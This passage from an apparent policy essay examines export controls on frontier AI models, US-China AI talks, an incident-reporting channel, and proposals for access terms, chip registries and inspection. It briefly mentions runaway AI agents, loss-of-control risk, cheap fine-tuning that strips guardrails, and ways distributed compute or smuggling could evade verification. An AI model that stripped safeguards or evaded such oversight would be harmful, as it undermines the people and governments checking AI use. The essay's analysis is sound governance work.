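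Restrictions may also protect rivals from third parties. Fearon thinks the most serious security risk from advanced AI is that individuals and small groups could use it to make biological or chemical weapons, not that one great power could use it to defeat another. The United States and China both have an interest in preventing this. Preventing such attacks would also help avoid a war that neither had planned, since a government might blame its rival for an attack by someone else.

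### The record of the chip controls

The American chip controls of October 2022 denied China chips that mattered more to its AI developers than access to any one American model. Over the next four years, China responded mainly with restrictions of its own. The Cairo Review reports that by May 2025 these included export bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which threatened production at electric car companies. China's draft controls on AI models followed in October 2026. Both governments have loosened some controls during negotiations.

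Four years of peace under the controls count against any claim that denying technology to a rival quickly leads to war, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. If the yearly risk of war was 0.5 per cent without the controls and they doubled it to 1 per cent, the chance of four peaceful years would fall only from about 98 to 96 per cent, so the record barely helps to distinguish the two cases. A doubling would still matter a great deal when the possible war is between nuclear powers.

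The June order against Anthropic is an even poorer test. Anthropic did not sell its services in China, so Chinese customers who followed the company's rules lost little. The order was also too brief to change the balance of power.

### The US–China dialogue

Talks on AI between the United States and China began before the latest restrictions and continued after them. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Xi supported an emergency channel when he met President Biden in California in 2023. A meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, but that November the two leaders agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Officials told the newspaper that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing had revived the idea.

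Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The order against Anthropic came a month later and did not end the dialogue.

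In late September, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave examples such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents.

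China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Less than three weeks after the summit, China published its draft controls. On 10 November, Bessent still expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit scheduled for 18 and 19 November. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November.

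The two governments can restrict technology and talk about its dangers in the same week. If an incident channel counts as progress, this contradicts the Cairo Review essay's prediction that American policy would keep blocking progress on an international safety regime. But it doesn't show that restrictions are harmless. They dominated the talks in 2024, and the 2026 talks went better partly because alarm about Mythos gave both sides something else to discuss.

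An incident channel deals with accidents and attacks by third parties. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, which is one way a war might begin. It can't remove a government's fear of falling permanently behind, because neither side has offered to limit its lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In the preventive-war model, the same belief gives China a reason to wait rather than attack.

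## What the cases share, and proposals for agreed terms of access

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 gives other countries no assurance that they can keep using frontier models. Researchers have proposed terms of access that producer states and their customers could settle in advance, and earlier controls offer some evidence about which terms might last.

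| | Nuclear technology | Encryption | US weights rule, 2025 | June 2026 order | China's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state controls | Fissile material, plants, designs | Products with long keys | Weights of the largest closed models | Foreigners' access to two models | Weights, code and training methods of leading models |
| How easily others can copy it | Designs easily, material not at all | At almost no cost | At almost no cost, once they have the file | Hard to copy, since users never receive the weights | Weights and code easily, know-how slowly |
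| Number of suppliers | Five main reactor exporters | Makers in 35 countries besides the US by 1999 | A few American and Chinese developers | One, with close competitors | Several Chinese developers, with American competitors |
| Can the state detect breaches? | Often, but sometimes years late | Rarely | Rarely, and only after the transfer | Only if the developer knows who its users are | Rarely, unless a company publishes the weights |
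| What denied states can get | Reactors and fuel, if they accept inspection | Weaker encryption | Remote access and open-weight models | Nothing from these two models | Remote access and published weights |
| Did other suppliers join? | Most did, but Pakistan did not | Partly, until 2000 | No | No | No |
| Result so far | Still in force, though several states built bombs | Slowed use, then mostly ended in 2000 | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Not final in early December 2026 |

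Nuclear controls have lasted much longer than the others. Most suppliers joined them, and countries that accepted inspection could buy reactors and fuel. But uranium and plutonium are also far easier to count than software, so the comparison can't show how much of the controls' success came from offering access in exchange for inspection.

The US government gave up both of its controls on AI models before anyone could find out whether they worked, whereas the encryption controls ended after years of copying and foreign competition. Foreign customers therefore have to worry about policy changes in Washington as well as the rules themselves.

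### Making, copying and using a model

Frontier AI, like nuclear technology, is hard to produce. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This is a good reason to expect controls on chips and chipmaking machines to work for a time. The case for controls on finished models is weaker, because several developers in two rival countries make models near the frontier.

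Once a model's weights are publicly available, it is more like encryption software. Anyone can copy it, and banks, hospitals and law firms have ordinary uses for it. Reactors have civilian value too, but their buyers are governments and large power companies, which can sign an agreement and let inspectors in. A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot ask each user to do the same.

Remote access is more like the supply of reactor fuel, since the customer needs the supplier's cooperation for as long as it wants the service. The customer has to trust the supplier not to cut it off, so terms for remote access have to protect the customer. A state that hands over weights has to trust the recipient not to misuse them or pass them on, and has no remedy if the recipient does, so terms of access for weights have to protect the supplier.

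### Published criteria and notice

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate for continued access to AI as they do for supplies of energy and military equipment. They suggest that these states ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if they lose access anyway.

Rasser proposes that Congress set up an independent agency to review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then order a temporary restriction, but it would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the government missed that deadline. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while a risk of moderate misuse could justify limiting who may use the model.

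If this procedure had existed in June 2026, a temporary order could have lasted until mid-July, about two weeks longer than the real one. But the agency would have had a choice of remedies. If the 72-hour check had confirmed Anthropic's claim that weaker models could write the same exploit code, the agency could have asked for a patch and left both models running.

Advance notice is the weakest part of these proposals. A government that fears an attack won't give two weeks' notice if spies could use the time to finish their work, and even under Rasser's procedure foreign customers would get reasons afterwards rather than a warning. The procedure would also need funding. Rasser wants to build on CAISI, which he reports has about 30 staff, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

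Published criteria are useful only if officials follow them. Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026) reports an interview with the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, who had publicly attacked Anthropic's chief executive earlier in the year. If officials use export controls to discipline companies, a hospital in Lyon could lose access because of a dispute between an American company and the Pentagon, and a list of dangerous capabilities wouldn't help it predict when.

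The United States has not published its criteria. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August 2026 but declined to release it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

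### Exemptions for allies

A government can exempt whole countries or particular organisations. The January 2025 rule on model weights granted exemptions by country, with a licence exception for companies from listed allies. The law firm Wiley describes this exception in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

Woodward and Rogoyski prefer to exempt organisations, so that national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states would keep access even if the producer state cut off everyone else. This looks like the better design, because these organisations lose most from a cut-off. It is also much easier for a developer to confirm that a customer is the Danish cyber agency than to check the nationality of millions of users.

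Rasser goes further and proposes that allies recognise each other's security evaluations. He would start with an existing network of ten governments that cooperate on testing AI, and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Common test standards would come next, and common export controls much later. Hoefer had earlier suggested shared testing laboratories and licences agreed in advance with trusted partners.

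Rasser admits that allies are looking for ways around the United States "for a reason". He still expects them to join, because most of the frontier models they use are American and few of them could test these models alone. But mutual recognition requires each country's testers to have access to the models, and in September 2026 the White House briefly asked American developers to stop giving the British institute new models.

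The main weakness of an exemption is that the government that grants it can take it away. Holland & Knight list the allied licence exception among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026. Allies lost nothing, because BIS removed the control on weights at the same time. The June order was worse for them, because the exception did not cover access to a running model. To be safe from future restrictions, an ally would need a treaty or an act of Congress that limits the power to impose them.

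An exemption for close allies also does nothing for Brazil or Indonesia, which may resent the restriction more if their richer competitors escape it.

### Shared controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement

If only one country restricts a model, customers can buy from another country. The Wassenaar Arrangement already coordinates its members' control lists, so it is the obvious place to agree on common restrictions.

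SIPRI proposes several ways to use it. Members could add entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make it easier to classify the models and training data behind them. They could publish guidance on when a general model counts as "specially designed" or "required" for a controlled item, since countries now interpret these tests differently. They could also say which uses of AI should trigger controls, with fully autonomous weapons as one candidate, and extend their controls on military uses to more high-risk customers.

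Agreeing on which uses are unacceptable may be the hardest part. An official who receives an application to export material for chemical weapons can consult a treaty. SIPRI finds no comparable agreement on which military uses of AI are too dangerous, despite years of discussion, so two governments could apply the same control list entry and reach opposite decisions. It also warns that export controls can't cover every widely useful model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

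Wassenaar's membership is also a problem, because China, the only other producer state, does not belong, and Russia, which does, could block a new entry. The Wassenaar lists cover transfers of goods, software and technology, so an agreed entry for weights would not settle whether a foreigner who uses a chatbot has received an export. The arrangement could help with a model built to guide missiles or identify faces, but it is unlikely to produce common terms for general-purpose models.

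### Controls on computing, use and cloud customers

Chatham House proposes three layers of control, because a determined buyer can usually get round any single one. Governments would set thresholds for the computing power used in training. They would also control who may use a finished model, for what tasks, and on what scale. Finally, cloud companies would have to verify customers who access frontier systems through their data centres.

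If each of the three layers independently stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight would get past them all. In practice the layers would not be independent, since a false identity that deceives a cloud company will probably deceive the model's developer too. The second layer does not apply to open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

The second layer is still an improvement on the June order. A government could require a developer to block requests for exploit code from unvetted users while a foreign engineering company kept using the same model for its drawings. As with Fable 5, this would work only if the guardrails held.

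Chatham House sees two weaknesses in its proposal. If each country applies the layers alone, buyers will look for gaps between national rules, as brokers and resellers have reportedly done in the spyware trade. And because American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, the controls will last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to. Chatham House recommends spreading infrastructure across like-minded states so that no single government controls every layer. This would address the fear of being cut off, but it would require the United States to give up some of the power that makes the controls effective.

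### Access in return for inspection

The most ambitious proposals copy the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gain access to a technology by accepting inspection. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and check whether each country regulates frontier training properly. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips.

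Inspectors can't count copies of a model, so this plan sensibly has them count chips instead. Each advanced chip would get a unique number in a registry, and auditors would follow the chip from owner to owner and make random checks. Later chips might include features that report their location or use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a stricter draft. Countries would have to switch off their AI chips unless inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for prohibited training. The draft gives countries a weaker reason to join than the nuclear treaty did, because it mostly lets them keep what they already own, while the treaty let countries that accepted inspection buy reactors they did not have.

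In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes basing access on inspections of models rather than countries. Approved auditors would use standards from a neutral technical body to test whether each model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to assess the risk of losing control of it. Certified models, including Chinese open-weight ones, could then cross borders, and hosting companies would refuse the rest. The plan depends on each government trusting tests done under the other's rules. For open-weight models, a certificate would also be weak evidence of the safety of later versions. In a 2026 paper also called *The Open Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine a model's guardrails.

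Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a monitored alternative drives people to suppliers nobody oversees. He would let open weights circulate and build checks into chips that could prove what kind of work the chips were doing. But chips already in use lack these features, and he accepts that the plan raises questions about civil liberties.

### What an inspector could verify

Inspectors can check large data centres fairly well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows several methods from the IAEA, including tamper-evident cameras and checks of a data centre against its design documents to rule out hidden rooms. Infrared satellite images and suppliers' records could help find undeclared sites. Belfield thinks a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide.

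Smaller sites pose a greater problem. A data centre with 1,000 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, would need almost eight years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Fifty such centres working together could do it in about two months if the connections between them caused no delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore casts doubt on whether inspectors could ignore sites with even a few hundred chips. Smuggling adds to the difficulty. Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips within about eight months.

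Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends a calculation to randomly chosen chips and checks whether the answer comes back on time. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work, without revealing what that work is. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the recorded work and compare the results.

Another option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since training on many chips usually requires much faster connections than answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this promising and relatively hard to fake, but lists many drawbacks. The method may also stop working if developers change how they train models. Closer inspection would settle more doubts but would expose commercial and military secrets.

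None of these methods can show that a copy of the weights has stayed where it should. Chip inspections can limit who trains the next frontier model, but not who holds the current one, and they become less effective at this as training methods improve. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would make much less sense if such improvements, or training spread over many small sites, became important enough.

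### Why a state would trust the promise

Importing states have reason to doubt a promise of access in return for inspection. Nuclear suppliers added conditions to the exchange that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's offer of more chips in return for better security, so a company that had rebuilt its data centre to qualify would have wasted the money.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that such assurances are "never fully credible" and that AI makes the problem worse because private companies own the models. A government can promise not to restrict a model, but it can't easily promise that the developer will stay in business or keep the model on sale.

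Some states could retaliate if the producer broke its word. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to bring such strengths into the negotiations. Most countries have nothing comparable, though they might bargain as a group. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lobby against a cut-off, but that did not prevent the June order.

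An imperfect promise of access can still be useful. Suppose a backup system costs a government $50 million a year and a sudden loss of access would cost $500 million. The backup pays for itself if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above 10 per cent. On these invented figures, a guarantee that reduced the risk from 20 to 5 per cent would make the backup poor value. Governments may still want a backup for hospitals and power grids, where the possible losses are much larger.

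A producer state could make its promise more believable by giving up some of its power to break it. For example, it could let trusted governments store the weights of a closed model about a year old and provide newer models remotely. By UK AISI's estimates, open-weight models match the cyber skills of frontier models in well under a year, so stealing the older weights would give a thief little that was not already available. The recipient would keep a working model whatever the US government later decided, provided it had the chips to run it. An Indonesian ministry would still depend on the United States for those chips, because exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia since November 2026.
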